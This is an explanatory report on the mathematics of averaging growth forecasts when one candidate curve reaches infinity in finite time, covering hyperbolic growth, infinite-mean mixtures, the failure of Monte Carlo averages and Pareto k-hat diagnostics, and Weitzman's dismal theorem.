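# Averaging forecasts when one candidate curve reaches infinity in finite time

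## What does it mean for a forecast curve to reach infinity on a date?

Forecasters often project a growing quantity, such as the world's population or economic output, by fitting a curve to its past and extending the curve forward. Several curves may fit the past about equally well but give very different forecasts. A forecaster who cannot choose between them can assign each curve a probability and average the curves, using the probabilities as weights. Central banks, policy institutions and private forecasters increasingly combine the outputs of several models, according to *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026).

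A hyperbolic curve passes every finite number before a particular date, called its blow-up date, and on that date its formula gives infinity. Mathematicians call this a finite-time singularity. An exponential curve also eventually exceeds any number, but it has a finite value on every date. The economist Robert Solow (1994) joked in *Perspectives on Growth Theory* that it is one thing for a quantity to exceed any bound eventually and quite another for it to do so "before Christmas". If a forecaster gives a hyperbolic curve any probability above zero, the average forecast can be infinite too.

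### Growth rates and the curves they produce

Growth curves are easiest to tell apart by their growth rates. If y is the quantity and dy/dt is the amount it gains per year, the growth rate is (dy/dt)/y, the gain divided by the current size.

In exponential growth, this rate is a constant, s, so every doubling takes the same time. The equation dy/dt = s·y has the solution y = y0·e^(st), where y0 is the starting value.

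In logistic growth, the relative growth rate falls as the quantity y approaches a ceiling K, following the equation dy/dt = s·y·(1 − y/K). While y is small compared with K, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the curve looks exponential. The relative growth rate drops to s/2 at half the ceiling and approaches zero near the ceiling, which gives the curve its S-shape.

In hyperbolic growth the rate rises with the level:

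growth rate = s·y^B, with B greater than 0

The exponent B is the scale effect. Doubling the quantity doubles its growth rate if B is 1, and raises it by about 41% if B is 0.5. *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* (Roodman, 2020) traces the equation to von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, whose 1960 fit to world population reached infinity on Friday 13 November 2026. They reasoned that a population's growth rate can depend on its size because people copy one another's inventions, and a larger population has more inventions to copy. Exponential growth needs no such contact, since two populations that each grow at 2% a year still grow at 2% when counted together.

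The hyperbolic curve can also be derived from the logistic one in a few steps. In *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, Johansen and Sornette (2001) start from a logistic equation whose growth rate is proportional to the room left under the ceiling, K − y. They then let the ceiling rise with the population, because farming, fertilisers and vaccines allow the Earth to support more people. If the ceiling rises more than proportionally, K becomes so much larger than y that the "− y" is negligible, and the growth rate increases as a power of y. So the same basic equation can produce a curve that levels off or one that reaches infinity in finite time, depending on what the forecaster assumes about the ceiling.

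Growth is superexponential when its percentage rate rises over time, so that each doubling takes less time than the last. Hyperbolic growth is one kind, and the other kinds need not reach infinity in finite time.

### Where the date comes from

Multiplying the hyperbolic growth rate by y gives the equation to solve:

dy/dt = s·y^(1+B)

The trick is to follow y^(−B) instead of y. By the chain rule, its rate of change is −B·y^(−B−1)·dy/dt. Substituting the equation for dy/dt cancels every power of y and leaves −sB, a constant. So y^(−B) falls in a straight line from its starting value:

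y^(−B) = y0^(−B) − sBt

y = (y0^(−B) − sBt)^(−1/B)

A falling straight line has to hit zero, and this one does so at

t = y0^(−B)/(sB)

Since y^(−B) is 1 divided by y^B, y goes to infinity when y^(−B) reaches zero. The date depends on the starting level, the growth coefficient and the scale effect.

Two invented curves will serve as a running example. Both start at 1 and initially grow by 25% a year (a continuous rate, which compounds to about 28% over a year if it stays constant). The first is exponential, e^(0.25t). The second is hyperbolic, (1 − t/10)^(−2.5), with s = 0.25 and B = 0.4. It reaches infinity at 1/(0.25 × 0.4), which is year 10.

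| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | Growth rate of the hyperbolic curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 25% a year |
| 5 | 3.5 | 5.7 | 50% a year |
| 9 | 9.5 | 316 | 250% a year |

Halfway to the blow-up date, the two curves differ by a factor of about 1.6, which noisy data could easily hide. One year before that date, the factor is 33. After that, each tenfold cut in the remaining time multiplies the hyperbolic curve by another 316, so it reaches 100,000 at year 9.9 and about 32 million at year 9.99.

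The exponential curve always takes 2.8 years to double. The hyperbolic curve takes 2.4 years to double the first time, 1.8 the second and 1.4 the third. Each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, so the durations form a geometric series with a finite sum. The curve therefore doubles infinitely many times, and reaches infinity, in exactly 10 years.

Johansen and Sornette point out that any positive power, however small, is enough for the curve to reach infinity in finite time. Solow worked through an example from economic growth theory in which 20% more capital yields slightly more than 21% more output, a departure from proportionality that might be too small to detect. In the notation above, B is 0.05. If a country like France or Germany invested a tenth of its output and started with capital worth about a year's output, its output would reach infinity in about 200 years.

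### Superexponential growth that stays finite

The hyperbolic formula is one case of a more general rule. Suppose a quantity A grows at a speed that depends only on its current level, dA/dt = f(A), with f(A) always positive. At level A, a small climb of dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up these times from the starting level A0 to infinity gives the blow-up date:

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A0 to infinity

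The curve reaches infinity on that date if the integral is finite, and never does if the integral diverges. Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, states this as a necessary and sufficient condition for any reasonably smooth positive f. Mathematicians call it Osgood's test (*A generalization of Osgood's test and a comparison criterion for integral equations*, 2010). For exponential growth, the integral of 1/(sy) is a logarithm, which increases without limit. For hyperbolic growth, the integral is y0^(−B)/(sB), the same date as before.

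Between these two lies a narrow strip of growth laws that are superexponential and never blow up. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, a study of how fast AI systems might improve if they helped to build their successors, takes the simplest of them:

dA/dt = A·log(A)

Here the growth rate is log(A), the natural logarithm of A, which rises without limit as A rises, so each doubling is quicker than the last. If L = log(A), then L's rate of change is (dA/dt)/A, which equals L. So L grows exponentially, and A grows as the exponential of an exponential, A = A0^(e^t). (The start has to be above 1, since the logarithm is otherwise zero or negative and A doesn't grow.) From a start of 2, the curve reaches 6.6 after one unit of time, 168 after two and 1.1 million after three. The value is still finite on every date, because the integral of 1/(A·log(A)) is log(log(A)), which rises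 extremely slowly but has no limit.

Squaring log(A) in the formula makes the curve reach infinity in finite time. The same substitution then gives dL/dt = L², a hyperbolic equation in L, and a curve that starts from A = 2 reaches infinity after 1.44 units of time. It initially grows more slowly than the curve that never reaches infinity, at a rate of 48% per unit of time compared with 69%.

The climb from the starting level to any finite level takes a finite time under all of these laws. Whether the whole integral converges depends on how f behaves at levels beyond any that people have observed. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* concludes that measurements over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a blow-up unless the forecaster makes strong assumptions about the formula. The usual assumption is that f is a power of A, and every superexponential curve in that family reaches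 infinity. If a forecaster writes dy/dt = s·y^(1+B) and finds B above zero, the infinity therefore comes partly from the data and partly from the choice of formula.

Superexponential curves that stay finite also have a history in economics. In 1988, the demographer Ronald Lee published a model in which population and technology speed each other up. Roodman observes that its solutions are double exponentials, which can grow ever faster without reaching infinity on any date.

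### An infinity that hardly anyone believes in

People who use hyperbolic curves rarely expect the quantity to become infinite. Ord doubts that anyone who models runaway AI progress this way expects it to. Solow immediately followed his 200-year calculation with a warning that such a figure "should never be taken literally". Johansen and Sornette treat the singularities in such models as idealisations that mark a coming change of regime and are "not present in reality".

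Forecasters who use such a curve believe it may describe a long stretch of the path and then fail. People already treat exponential curves this way. Bacteria in a dish multiply exponentially until they run short of food, and nobody rejects the exponential model of their first few hours for that reason. Ord makes the same allowance for the hyperbola, except that it will probably fail at an earlier date than an exponential would, though not necessarily at a lower level.

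*Modeling the Human Trajectory* (Roodman 2020) fits a curve to gross world product, the value of everything the world economy produces in a year. The curve reaches infinity in 2047, and its projections quickly become absurd as that date approaches. World product was about $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars. The curve puts it at $500 trillion in 2037, $30.7 quadrillion at the start of 2046, and $1.9 quintillion eleven months later. Roodman gives several reasons why the real economy would depart from the curve. Inventions arrive in separate steps and take time to spread, whereas the equation compounds them continuously (Ord takes this much further, with an argument about the time each round of a feedback loop needs). The flow of energy from the sun is also limited, and people change what they do when their circumstances change.

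On some measures, a value can reach infinity without anything physically impossible happening. Engineers rate a machine by its mean time between failures, so a machine that never fails has an infinite score, though it scores only 100% when measured by the percentage of tasks done correctly. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* notes that the time horizon of AI systems behaves somewhat like this. This measure, from the evaluation group METR, is the length of task, in human working time, that a system completes with a stated success rate. An infinite time horizon would mean that the system reliably handles the benchmark's kind of task at any length, but it would not show how capable the system is at anything else.

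The infinity does little harm when someone looks at a hyperbolic curve by itself. A reader of Roodman's projection can take the 2037 figure as a serious possibility, give little weight to the 2046 figure and ignore the rest. But an average includes the curve's value at the date in question, whether or not anyone believes the curve still applies there.

### Weights, mixtures and what to read off them

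The probability that a forecaster gives to one candidate curve is its model weight, w. With two candidates, the hyperbolic curve gets w and the exponential gets 1 − w. Each candidate may come with its own uncertainty, in which case it supplies a whole distribution, a statement of how probable each range of values is. The combined forecast is a mixture: for any number x,

chance that y is at most x = w × (that chance under the hyperbolic curve) + (1 − w) × (that chance under the exponential curve)

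A mixture, which statisticians also call a linear pool, is like a two-stage lottery that first picks a curve according to the weights and then draws a value from that curve's forecast. The weights usually must be nonnegative and sum to one, as the review *Forecast combinations* (2022) describes.

A mixture is a full distribution, but most readers want a single number from it. One option is the mean, the probability-weighted average of the possible values. *Forecast combinations* sets out that a mixture's mean equals the weighted sum of the candidates' means. Another option is a quantile, the value below which a stated share of the probability lies. The median is the 50% quantile. Quantiles do not combine as simply as means, and a mixture's median generally differs from the weighted average of the candidates' medians.

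In the running example, suppose the hyperbolic curve gets a weight of 10%. In year 9 the forecast is 9.5 with 90% probability and 316 with 10% probability. The mean is 0.9 × 9.5 + 0.1 × 316, or about 40, which neither curve predicts. The median is 9.5. By year 9.9 the mean has passed 10,000, nearly all of it from the hyperbolic curve, while the median is 11.9. In year 10 the hyperbolic curve is infinite, so the mean is infinite too, as it would be even if the curve's weight were one in a million. The median in year 10 is 12.2.

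This version of the example unrealistically fixes the blow-up date at exactly year 10. Nobody who fits a hyperbolic curve to real data knows the date that precisely; Roodman's estimate of 2047 has a margin of error of 16 years either way. A more realistic version, used later in this report, keeps the same exponential curve but makes the blow-up equally likely to occur at any moment between year 8 and year 18. If the hyperbolic curve is right, the chance that it has already reached infinity is zero until year 8, 20% at year 10 and 50% at year 13.

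## When does the average of the curves stop existing?

Statisticians say that the mean of a non-negative quantity is infinite, or does not exist, if the probability-weighted sum of its possible values grows without limit. If a mixture includes a hyperbolic curve, the mixture's mean is infinite from the curve's blow-up date on, and possibly earlier if the forecaster is unsure of that date.

### When the blow-up date is known

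In the running example with a fixed blow-up date, the mean of the mixture is

mean = (1 − w) × e^(0.25t) + w × (1 − t/10)^(−2.5)

Both terms are finite until year 10, when the hyperbolic term, and with it the mean, becomes infinite.

After year 10 the formula has no real value, because it raises a negative number to the power −2.5. By the usual convention, a curve that reaches infinity stays there, and Roodman likewise treats infinity as a boundary that no path leaves. A programmer has to code this rule explicitly. Many programs return "not a number" for the hyperbolic curve in year 11, and a routine that skips such entries will then average the exponential curve alone, without warning. The error is harder to spot with B = 0.5, because the power is then −2 and the formula gives an ordinary positive number after the blow-up date, so the curve appears to come back down from infinity.

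The mean climbs steeply just before the date:

| Weight on the hyperbolic curve | Mean in year 9 | Year 9.9 | Year 9.99 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 25 | 5,000 | 1.6 million | infinite |
| 1% | 13 | 1,000 | 320,000 | infinite |
| 0.1% | 9.8 | 112 | 32,000 | infinite |

At year 9.9 the exponential curve contributes about 12 to each of these means. The rest is the weight w × 100,000, so the mean is nearly proportional to w. Lowering the weight from 1% to 0.1% cuts the mean from about 1,000 to 112, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would reliably distinguish those two weights. From year 10 on, the size of the weight makes no difference, as long as it is above zero.

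Giving the hyperbolic curve a very small weight delays the problem only briefly. The curve grows tenfold whenever the time left before the blow-up date shrinks by a factor of 2.5, and that offsets a tenfold cut in its weight. With a weight of 5%, the mean passes 5,000 about five weeks before that date, and with a weight of one in a million, it still does so about 12 hours before.

### When the date is uncertain

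If the hyperbolic curve is right, F(t) is the probability that its blow-up date has come by time t. The curve has probability w, so the mixture puts a probability of w·F(t) on infinity. In the version of the running example where the date is equally likely to fall anywhere between year 8 and year 18, a weight of 5% gives a 1% probability of infinity in year 10, 2.5% in year 13 and 5% from year 18 on. Any positive probability of infinity makes the mean infinite, so the mean is infinite whenever F(t) is above zero.

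The earliest possible blow-up date therefore determines when the mean becomes infinite, regardless of which date is most likely. Suppose each possible blow-up date T has its own curve, (1 − t/T)^(−2.5), which starts at 1 like the others. If these curves have a total weight of 5%, the mean of the mixture is 6.3 in year 7, 27 at year 7.9 and 614 at year 7.99. It is infinite from year 8, although the median blow-up date is year 13. When the date was fixed at year 10, the mean stayed finite two years longer.

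The example has a firm earliest blow-up date only because it uses a uniform distribution. The distributions that statisticians usually choose for uncertain parameters have no such limit. The blow-up date is y0^(−B)/(sB), so it gets closer as the growth coefficient s increases. If s is lognormal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve, it can take any positive value, including values large enough to put the blow-up date tomorrow.

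Suppose s has a median of 0.25, its logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.33, and B is still 0.4. The blow-up date then has about a two-in-three chance of falling between year 7.2 and year 13.9. It has about a 1.5 in a trillion chance of falling within the first year, and about a one in 10^136 chance of falling within the first day. The mean is still infinite from the first day, because even that last probability is positive.

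A normal distribution for s has the same effect, since it has no upper limit. Roodman draws parameters from a joint normal distribution when simulating future paths of world product. His model also includes random shocks to the economy at every moment, and these alone have the same effect. Even when all the parameters are known, his formula gives a positive share of paths that have reached infinity at every time after the start.

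The probability of a blow-up by time t, w·F(t), shows when a blow-up is likely, which the mean cannot do because it is infinite from the first day. With lognormal uncertainty and a weight of 5%, this probability is less than one in ten trillion by year 1 and 2.5% by year 10.

### Paths that have not blown up yet

In the uniform version of the example, the mean is already infinite at exactly year 8, when F(t) is still zero. No path has reached infinity by then, but some are about to, and their values are so large that the sum has no limit.

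To see why, treat the blow-up date T as random and hold s and B fixed. Before its blow-up date, the hyperbolic curve is

y = (sB(T − t))^(−1/B)

The curve is above some large number x only if very little time is left:

y > x exactly when T − t < x^(−B)/(sB)

So the chance that y is finite but above x is the chance that T falls in a short interval that begins at t and has length x^(−B)/(sB). The probability of a short interval is roughly its length times the probability density there. Writing f(t) for the density of the blow-up date just after t,

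chance that y is finite and above x ≈ f(t) × x^(−B)/(sB)

As x grows, only the factor x^(−B) changes, so the tail index is B. The result needs f(t) to be positive. In year 7 of the example it is zero, because no date before year 8 is possible, and the mean is finite. (The example also fixes the starting level at 1, so s varies with the date. Over such a short interval it barely varies, and the tail index is the same.)

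For tails of this kind, the mean is infinite when the tail index is 1 or less (Chen and Wang, 2024, *Infinite-mean models in risk management*). The variance is infinite when the index is 2 or less.

The running example has B = 0.4. In year 10, if the hyperbolic curve is right, there is about a 1% chance that it is finite but above 100,000, and a 0.01% chance that it is finite but above 10 billion. The 1% chance adds at least 1,000 to the curve's mean, because 1% of 100,000 is 1,000. Likewise, the 0.01% chance adds at least a million. Each time the threshold rises by a factor of 100,000, the chance of exceeding it falls only by a factor of 100, so the lower bound on the mean grows 1,000-fold and the mean cannot be finite.

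The borderline case is B = 1, where the curve is proportional to 1/(T − t), or one divided by the waiting time. Chen and Wang point out that if U is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1, then 1/U has an infinite mean, because U can be arbitrarily close to zero. The waiting time can also be arbitrarily close to zero. When B is below 1, the curve is proportional to 1/(T − t) raised to a power above 1, which makes the tail even heavier.

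### Two published estimates

Roodman's preferred estimate of B for gross world product is 0.55, which is well below 1, so the mean is infinite even among paths that have not blown up. The tail is also heavy compared with those in other fields. Chen and Wang collect estimates between 0.6 and 0.7 for losses from nuclear accidents and cyber attacks.

The economist Michael Kremer estimated B at 1.22 for world population up to 1960. With that value, the paths that have not blown up have a finite mean and an infinite variance. The mixture still has an infinite mean if w·F(t) is above zero, because a high B does not remove the paths that have already reached infinity.

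The mean for population may be infinite even without the paths that have blown up. The derivation treats only the date as random, but B is also an estimate, and Kremer's has a standard error of 0.112. If a bell curve describes that uncertainty, there is about a 2.5% chance that the true B is below 1, so averaging over the possible values of B gives an infinite mean. The estimate also depends on the method used. Roodman's own fit to population gives a B of about 0.5, which is below 1 and about half of another of Kremer's estimates, 1.03.

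For world product, the conclusion also holds when more than the date is random. Roodman's model has shocks throughout, and he derives the distribution of y^(−B), which reaches zero when y reaches infinity. In the version he fits to world product, the density of y^(−B) just above zero is finite and positive. The chance that y^(−B) lies between zero and x^(−B) is therefore roughly proportional to x^(−B) when x is large. This is the chance that y is finite and above x, so the tail index is again B.

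### Averages on other scales

Forecasters often work with the logarithm of a fast-growing quantity, but the mean of log(y) also becomes infinite once w·F(t) is above zero, because the logarithm of infinity is infinity. Before then, taking logarithms reduces the effect of large values. In the fixed-date example with a weight of 5%, the mean of log(y) at year 9.99 is 3.24, which corresponds to a value of about 25, while the ordinary mean is 1.6 million.

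Among paths that have not blown up, the mean of log(y) exists for any positive B. The chance that y is above x falls like x^(−B), so the chance that log(y) is above u falls like e^(−Bu), which is fast enough for the mean to be finite.

Across the same paths, y^p has a finite mean if p is less than B. For world product, B is estimated at 0.55, so the square root of output (p = 0.5) has a finite mean, but output itself (p = 1) does not.

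The mean of 1/y exists for any weight and date. When y is infinite, 1/y counts as zero, and since both curves in the example start at 1 and grow, 1/y always lies between 0 and 1. Roodman likewise counts paths that have reached infinity as zero when calculating the mean of y^(−B). The drawback is that the hyperbolic curve hardly affects the mean of 1/y. In year 10 of the fixed-date example, with a 5% weight on the hyperbolic curve, the mean is 0.078. Converting back to y gives 1/0.078 = 12.8, compared with 12.2 for the exponential curve alone.

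### Why a simulation still gives a number

Forecasters usually estimate these means with Monte Carlo simulation, which draws thousands of possible outcomes at random and averages them. The answer will often be finite, even when the true mean is infinite.

One reason is that the sample may contain no infinite draws. In year 10 of the uniform example, with a weight of 5%, each draw has a 1% chance of being infinite. A forecaster who takes 100 draws has a 37% chance of drawing no infinite values and reporting a finite mean. With 1,000 draws, that chance is about one in 23,000. With the lognormal uncertainty described earlier, a forecaster looking at year 1 would need about 13 trillion draws to expect one infinite draw.

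A simulation that moves forward in finite time steps can't produce infinity. Roodman notes that it keeps producing larger finite numbers until the computer can no longer store them. The result then depends on the step size and the largest number the machine can hold, which acts as an accidental cap.

Suppose, then, that every draw is finite. With a tail index below 1, the average still doesn't settle down. Take the simplest tail with an index of 0.4, where the chance of exceeding x is exactly x^(−0.4). In a sample of n draws, the largest is typically around the value that has a one-in-n chance of being exceeded, which is n^2.5. When the forecaster divides by n to get the mean, this one draw contributes about n^1.5:

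| Number of draws | Typical size of the largest draw | Its contribution to the sample mean |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 1,000 | 32 million | 32,000 |
| 10,000 | 10 billion | 1 million |

The sum of all the draws is on average only about 1.7 times the largest draw, so taking ten times as many draws raises the typical sample mean about 32-fold. For any tail index B below 1, the factor is 10^(1/B − 1), which is about 6.6 for the world product estimate.

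Repeating the simulation with the same number of draws doesn't give a consistent answer either. If many forecasters each ran it once and compared their largest draws, the 75th percentile would be about 50 times the 25th. Using more draws per run does not narrow this gap.

The law of large numbers normally guarantees that a sample mean approaches the true mean as the sample grows. Chen and Wang explain that when the true mean is infinite, the sample mean goes to infinity with probability one, and Monte Carlo averaging no longer works. *Outliers, the Law of Large Numbers, Index of Stability and Heavy Tails* (2016) gives an intuitive reason: outliers become more probable as the index of stability falls.

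Any sample of finite draws has a finite mean, so Chen and Wang warn that a finite sample mean is no evidence that the true mean is finite. If the true mean is not finite, the figure a forecaster publishes depends partly on how long the computer ran.

When the tail index is a little above 1, the mean exists but is hard to estimate. At the population estimate of 1.22, taking ten times as many draws reduces the typical error by only about a third, compared with about two thirds if the variance were finite.

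### Checking the draws with Pareto k-hat

Statisticians can test for this problem using only the draws. Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry (2015) developed the test in *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* for a method that draws from a convenient distribution and then reweights the draws to match another. A few weights can be so large that they dominate the result. The same test works for the mean of any simulated quantity.

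From a sample of S draws, the check uses only the largest S/5 or 3√S, whichever is fewer. For a sample of 10,000, that is the largest 300. It then fits a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard distribution for extreme values, to these draws. When the tail is heavy, the distribution's shape parameter k is one divided by the tail index. The estimate of k is called the Pareto k-hat.

The mean does not exist when k is 1 or more. When k is between 0.5 and 1, the mean exists but the variance is infinite. Vehtari and colleagues found in simulations that estimates remain usable up to a k-hat of about 0.7. Above about 0.7, they converge too slowly to be practical, and the stated margins of error become unreliable.

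| Case | Tail index | k | Mean among paths that have not blown up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running example | 0.4 | 2.5 | infinite |
| World product | 0.55 | 1.8 | infinite |
| Population to 1960 | 1.22 | 0.82 | finite, but unreliable in a simulation |

*Pareto diagnostics*, from the developers of the widely used statistics program Stan, shows why a separate check is useful. It works through 4,000 draws from a Cauchy distribution, which is bell-shaped but has tails so heavy that it has no mean. The draws passed all the usual convergence checks, and their average of 0.33, with a stated standard error of 1.5, did not look alarming. But the k-hat was 1.0, and the software reported that the mean does not exist and that no number of draws would be enough.

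The guide also gives a minimum sample size for tails that do have a mean. It is 10^(1/(1 − k)) draws, which rises very steeply as k approaches 1. A k-hat of 0.69 requires about 1,700 draws, and the population estimate requires about 350,000.

The technique also includes a repair called Pareto smoothing, which replaces the most extreme draws with values from the fitted curve. It works well when k-hat is below 0.7. For the Cauchy draws, it changed the average from 0.33 to 0.97, but neither number is a meaningful estimate because the Cauchy distribution has no mean.

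k-hat is an estimate, so it can fall on the wrong side of 1. When Stan's developers kept only 400 of the Cauchy draws, k-hat was 0.95, which taken literally implies that the mean exists. But the recommended sample size was about 2 × 10^18, so a user would hardly have been misled.

A more serious limit for growth forecasts is that k-hat describes only the part of the tail that the draws reach. In the lognormal example, a million draws for year 1 would almost certainly all be modest numbers, with an average of about 1.3. The k-hat would be far below 0.5, so it would not reveal that the true mean is infinite. To find that out, the forecaster has to check whether the formula allows the curve to reach infinity by the forecast date.

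## Would the average be safe without the curve that reaches infinity?

Even without the hyperbolic curve, an average of exponential curves can be infinite. Each curve e^(gt) is finite on every date, but forecasters rarely know the growth rate g, and averaging over its possible values can produce the infinity.

### Exponential curves with an uncertain growth rate

Suppose g follows a normal distribution with mean μ and a known standard deviation σ. Then

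mean of e^(gt) = e^(μt + σ²t²/2)

This comes from multiplying the bell curve for g by e^(gt). The product is another bell curve of the same width, centred on μ + σ²t instead of μ. The area under it is the mean, which is finite on every date because the tail of a bell curve falls faster than e^(gt) rises.

It is still an odd forecast. Every candidate curve is exponential, but their mean is superexponential. With a mean growth rate of 25%, as in the running example, and a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the mean of the curves in year 10 is 13.8 and the median is 12.2. By year 100 the mean is about 270,000 times the median and is growing by 50% a year. Most of that mean comes from growth rates near 50%, although the forecaster gives rates above 50% only one chance in 3.5 million.

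With a slightly heavier tail, the mean reaches infinity on a definite date, even though every candidate curve stays finite. If g has a gamma distribution, a common choice for positive quantities, with shape 2.5 and a mean of 25%, 90% of the probability lies between about 6% and 55% a year. The mean of e^(gt) is exactly (1 − t/10)^(−2.5), the hyperbolic curve of the running example. For large g the density falls roughly like e^(−10g). By year 10 the factor e^(gt) has grown to e^(10g), which cancels that decline and makes the mean infinite.

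The normal case is also less safe than it looks, because it assumes that the forecaster knows the variance. Weitzman (2007), in *Structural Uncertainty and the Value of Statistical Life*, worked through what happens when the variance has to come from data. Suppose that n past growth rates and the future one are all draws from the same bell curve, with a known mean μ and an unknown variance. Each possible variance gives a normal distribution for g. If the forecaster starts from the standard uninformative prior and averages these distributions by their probabilities given the data, the result is a Student-t distribution with n degrees of freedom:

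density of g is proportional to (1 + (g − μ)²/(n·v))^(−(n+1)/2), where v is the sample variance

Far from μ, this density falls like g^(−(n+1)). For every t above zero, e^(gt) eventually grows faster than any power of g, so the mean is infinite. The mean is finite for any fixed variance, but it rises exponentially with the variance, while the probability of a large variance falls only as a power of the variance.

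The average is infinite only because it includes growth rates that nobody would seriously propose. With 30 past observations, a sample standard deviation of 5 points and a forecast for year 10, the density times e^(gt) shrinks as g rises until g is about 61 standard deviations above its mean, a growth rate of roughly 330% a year. It then rises forever, and returns to its height at the centre of the distribution when g is near 1,200% a year.

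Ordinary data can't easily show whether a distribution's mean is finite or infinite. *Weitzman meets Nordhaus* (Ikefuji, Laeven and colleagues, 2011) compared a normal distribution with a Student-t with 10 degrees of freedom as the source of random variation in economic output. At a moderate level of uncertainty, output stayed between half and twice its baseline with 97.8% probability in the normal version and 97.2% in the Student-t version. Yet the normal version has a mean of 1, while the Student-t version has an infinite mean.

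### Uncertain doubling times

Some forecasters instead express their uncertainty as a distribution over the doubling time. A lognormal is a natural choice, since a doubling time can't be negative. The growth rate g is log(2) divided by the doubling time, so it is lognormal too, and the mean of e^(gt) is infinite at every t above zero.

Suppose the doubling time has a median of 2.8 years, as for the exponential curve in the running example, and its logarithm has a standard deviation of 0.33. The table shows how much very short doubling times add to the mean after one year, rounded to the nearest power of ten.

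| Doubling time shorter than | Probability | Growth in one year, at least | Adds to the mean, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| a week | 10^(−51) | 10^16 | 10^(−35) |
| a day | 10^(−97) | 10^110 | 10^13 |
| an hour | 10^(−205) | 10^2,639 | 10^2,434 |

A normal distribution for the doubling time is no better. It has some density near zero, and Ikefuji and colleagues point out that when x is normal, 1/x has no mean. Neither the growth rate nor e^(gt) therefore has a mean.

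Replacing the hyperbola with a double exponential such as 2^(e^(gt)), which also speeds up but never reaches infinity, doesn't help either. If g is normal, e^(gt) is lognormal, and 2 raised to a lognormal power has an infinite mean. This is true at every t above zero, even if the forecaster knows the variance of g exactly.

### Expected utility runs into the same problem

Economists usually value uncertain outcomes by averaging utility instead of money. Their most common formula is power utility, C^(1−η)/(1−η), where C is consumption and η measures aversion to risk. (When η is 1, the formula becomes log(C).) If x is log(C), then C^(1−η) equals e^((1−η)x). This has the same form as e^(gt), with x in place of g and 1 − η in place of t. When η is 0, average utility is mean consumption.

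Geweke (2001), in *A note on some limitations of CRRA utility*, showed that small changes in the assumed distribution, or in what people knew beforehand, can mean that expected power utility no longer exists. Ñíguez, Paya and colleagues (2012), in *On the stability of the constant relative risk aversion (CRRA) utility*, restate the cases. If x is normal with known parameters, expected utility exists. If x follows a Student-t distribution, it doesn't exist for any η other than 1. It can also fail to exist when x is normal but people learn the parameters from data, for the reason given above.

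We can take little reassurance from the data about which case applies. Ñíguez and colleagues examined 598 months of US consumption growth up to October 2011. The sample kurtosis, a measure of how much extreme values matter, was 12.1, compared with 3 for a normal distribution, though three very extreme months raised it. Their remedy is to multiply a normal density by a polynomial. The resulting density fits the bulk of heavy-tailed data, and it keeps expected utility finite because its far tail still falls like a bell curve. No sample extends far enough into the tail to check whether real data do the same.

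### The dismal theorem

The best-known result of this kind is in Weitzman's *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). He asked how much consumption people today should give up to guarantee one extra unit for people about two centuries from now.

The model sets today's consumption at 1 and future consumption, after climate damage, at C. People have power utility, so an extra unit in the future is worth β·C^(−η) today, where β is a discount factor for time. With Y = log(C), this value is β·e^(−ηY). The danger now comes from the lower tail of Y, because a collapse in consumption makes Y very negative and an extra unit very valuable.

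Weitzman then writes Y as its mean plus a random shock multiplied by an unknown scale s. In the climate setting, s stands loosely for how strongly the planet and the economy respond to greenhouse gases. The prior probability of each s is proportional to s^(−k), the only form that does not depend on the units of measurement, and n observations update it. Under mild conditions on the shock's distribution, the forecast for Y has a power-law tail with exponent n + k. The probability of a disaster falls as a power of its depth, while the value of an extra unit rises exponentially with depth, so the average of that value diverges.

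Weitzman kept the price of a sure unit of future consumption finite by putting a floor under consumption. He tied the floor to how much a society would pay to reduce the risk of its own extinction. With η = 2, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption if that valuation is 100 times annual consumption per person, and about 0.1% if it is 1,000 times. Under the dismal theorem, for any n and k, the price grows without limit as the valuation rises and the floor approaches zero.

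More data of the same kind do not change this, because the order of the two limits matters. The price converges to its correct value as observations accumulate above a fixed floor, but for any fixed number of observations it rises without limit as the floor drops. Extra observations make the tail steeper, but exponential growth eventually outpaces the decay of any power law. In the growth example above, going from 30 observations to 300 only moves the turning point from 61 standard deviations to about 600. Observations mostly come from the middle of the distribution, so they provide little information about its far end.

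A prior that falls faster than any power of s would make the price finite, but Weitzman notes that the answer would then depend critically on that prior, which the data can't determine.

### Objections to the theorem

In *Cheering Up the Dismal Theorem*, McKitrick argues that the infinity comes from an approximation. The change in the logarithm of consumption is close to the percentage change only for changes of up to about 15%, and the theorem is about far larger ones. McKitrick replaces e^Y with 1 + Y, where Y is the exact percentage change, and spreads the possible outcomes evenly over a range. With η = 2, a discount rate of 2.3% over 200 years, and outcomes from a 25% loss to a 50% gain, insurance is worth 0.9% of current consumption. If the worst case is a 95% loss, insurance is worth 13.3%. Its price becomes infinite only if the range includes a total loss, and he argues that no insurance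 market could exist in that case.

The arithmetic is right, but McKitrick's prices are finite because his evenly spread outcomes stop short of total loss. The switch from logarithms to percentages contributes little, since Weitzman defines Y as the logarithm of consumption and C = e^Y therefore holds exactly. With η at 1 or more, any distribution with positive density at a 100% loss still gives an infinite price.

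Forecasting growth as a percentage doesn't keep the mean finite either. Suppose a quantity grows by a fraction r each year, so that it reaches (1 + r)^t after t years, and r has a Student-t distribution with n degrees of freedom. The mean is finite only while t is less than n. With 30 past observations, the mean is infinite from year 30 on, instead of immediately.

Other critics question the assumptions. According to McKitrick, Millner argues that a different and equally reasonable prior would give a thin tail. McKitrick also reports that Horowitz and Lange, as well as Karp, argue that any transfer of more than an infinitesimal amount raises future consumption above zero, which makes the transfer's value finite. Ikefuji and colleagues object that the theorem combines a mathematically incompatible utility function and distribution. A bounded utility function, for example, would avoid the divergence.

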